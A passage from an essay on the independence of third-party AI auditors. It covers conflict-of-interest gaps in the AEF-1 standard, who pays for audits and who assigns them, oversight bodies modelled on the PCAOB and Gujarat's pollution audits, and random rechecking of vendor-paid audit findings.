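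The bank can ask its vendor's auditor for the same information. It needs to know who chose the auditor, who paid, whether any payment depended on the result, and who could delay, cut or block the report. It should also ask what the vendor cut from the report.

Disclosure makes pressure on the auditor harder to hide but doesn't remove it, because an auditor who wants the vendor's business next year will still want it. Readers can allow for this, but they have no good way of knowing how much allowance to make.

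### The AEF-1 standard

According to Transluce's *Governance* page, Transluce founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, which published AEF-1, its standard and checklist for independent evaluations, in December 2025. Evaluators therefore wrote the standard for their own independence. METR, Transluce and the biosecurity group SecureBio were among the first to adopt it.

The standard bars the company under evaluation from having organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and requires the evaluator to disclose potential conflicts of interest. SecureBio goes further, saying that developers have "no authority" to redact its results to hide poor performance or unfavourable findings.

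Bak-Coleman, who has compared AEF-1 with conflict-of-interest rules in science and medicine, found several gaps:

- *Past and future jobs.* The checklist asks whether evaluators work for the company or its direct competitors at the same time as they evaluate it. It doesn't ask about recent jobs or pending offers. The scientific journal PNAS, by contrast, considers interests from the previous 48 months. One person on METR's November assessment of Anthropic had been discussing a job there. METR disclosed the talks, but the checklist answer on simultaneous employment was still "No".
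- *Competitors.* AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose a competitor's ownership stake but doesn't expressly prohibit a competitor from controlling them. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's assessors. There is no public evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire.
- *Donors.* The people who fund an evaluator can hold stakes in AI companies without disclosing them.

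None of these examples shows that anyone changed a finding. The gap about jobs is still serious, because an evaluator who expects an offer may have more to lose than one who already works for the company part-time. Adding a question about the past four years and any current job talks would easily fix it. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* already includes rules on disclosing conflicts and on cooling-off periods. The pressure to keep a company's goodwill, and with it future access, is much harder to remove with a checklist.

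### Changing who pays and who chooses

Limiting how much revenue an auditor gets from one client makes it easier to drop that client. If no client supplies more than 15% of a firm's income, losing one hurts the firm but doesn't put it out of business. But the auditor could still profit from a reputation for leniency, because it attracts other clients. In Gujarat, a fully booked team with 15 plants would have earned only about a fifteenth of its fees from each, yet false reports were common.

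A more basic problem with such a limit is that frontier AI has few companies to audit. Six companies signed the White House accord. A firm that earned all its income from auditing those six couldn't keep every client below 15% of that income, because six times 15% is only 90%. It would need other work or a higher limit.

*Assignment by a third party* stops the vendor from shopping for a lenient auditor or replacing a strict one. There is good evidence for it from Gujarat, at least in combination with the other changes. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* proposes a body that would accredit and fund AI evaluators and keep them independent. Such a body could also assign them. It would have to match skills to risks, because an expert on biological weapons may not know how to test a payment tool, and there are so few evaluators that some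 jobs may have only one or two candidates. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business. That would probably suit AI companies, though it would also give auditors more time to become friends with the client's staff.

The bank can copy part of this without waiting for a new institution. The vendor could name five audit firms it would accept, and the bank could pick one at random.

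*Pooled funding* keeps a single company from punishing its auditor by withholding payment. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a common fund paid for by frontier companies, with the Frontier Model Forum supplying the first money. The companies could still act together to shrink the fund if they disliked the results, and the Forum is their own industry body. Fixing contributions for several years and having someone outside the industry choose the auditors would be safer.

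Philanthropy now pays for much of this work, but Tech Policy Press calls this funding unpredictable and insufficient. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that many of the forum's twelve member organisations share funders and staff with one another and with the AI industry. Those ties could influence which risks evaluators study, even if no donor asks to see a report.

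An insurer could also pay for the audit. If the bank's insurer has to cover payments that the assistant sends to fraudsters, it loses money when an auditor misses a fault, so it has good reason to want accurate results on that requirement. It has much less reason to care about harms the policy excludes, such as bad advice to a bereaved customer. It might also keep the findings to itself, since knowing which vendors are risky would give it an advantage over other insurers.

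### Who audits the auditors?

Desai raises this question about the White House accord, and Brundage and colleagues also want an overseer for frontier AI auditors. The usual model is the PCAOB, which Congress created in 2002. It decides who may audit US-listed companies, and it investigates and fines auditors.

An overseer gives an auditor something to lose by pleasing the client, but listed companies still hire and pay their auditors. Duflo and colleagues note that Congress didn't adopt mandatory rotation of audit firms, although three former heads of the US securities regulator had testified in favor of it.

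The power to punish auditors is also not enough by itself. Gujarat's regulator could already strike off dishonest auditors, but it considered their reports so inaccurate that it reviewed them mostly as a formality. Factory owners went to court to have the audits abolished, arguing that the regulator didn't act on the results, but they lost the case.

The colleges' rechecks added a real chance that auditors who faked results would be caught. If an overseer repeats a random fifth of an auditor's results, an auditor who fakes one result has an 80% chance of escaping detection, and one who fakes ten has about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰). Rechecking works best for results that a second team can reproduce, so an overseer of AI audits would need the tested version, the prompts and the scoring rules as well as the report. For judgements, the overseer could check whether the auditor had the necessary evidence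 and followed its own method, as reviewers in accounting do.

An AI overseer would also need people who understand frontier models and don't depend on the companies for their next job. The EU's AI Office has begun to discuss who should qualify, at a workshop described in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

### Is a vendor-paid audit better than none?

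While there are few auditors, banning vendor payment would probably reduce the number of audits without improving them. There is no common fund to pay for audits yet, and a small bank can't afford to audit every supplier. According to an article that Stan links to, Anthropic already pays Faculty, an Accenture business that it chose as its first embedded evaluator, and said in the announcement that this isn't how it should work. If Anthropic had waited for a better system, nobody from Faculty would have examined its models in the meantime.

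Reputation also gives paid auditors some reason to be honest. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more, even in Gujarat. They expect reputation to matter more in markets with only a few large firms, but say recent American experience suggests that reputation isn't enough without regulatory oversight.

But a bad audit can be worse than none if it persuades the buyer to stop checking. A bank that might have tested the approval limit itself, knowing nobody else had, may skip the test if it holds a certificate. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed assessment system could do more to protect AI companies than people.

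For now, a vendor-paid audit is useful if the buyer considers the auditor's incentives. The buyer can place a lot of trust in unfavorable findings, because the auditor had strong commercial reasons to omit them. Favorable findings are less trustworthy, so someone needs to recheck some of them.

The bank can recheck just a few of the results. Suppose the vendor's auditor has marked 20 requirements verified, and four of those results are false. If the bank picks five at random and tests them properly, it has a 72% chance of including at least one of the four. It should pick the five after the report arrives, so that neither the vendor nor the auditor knows which ones to prepare.
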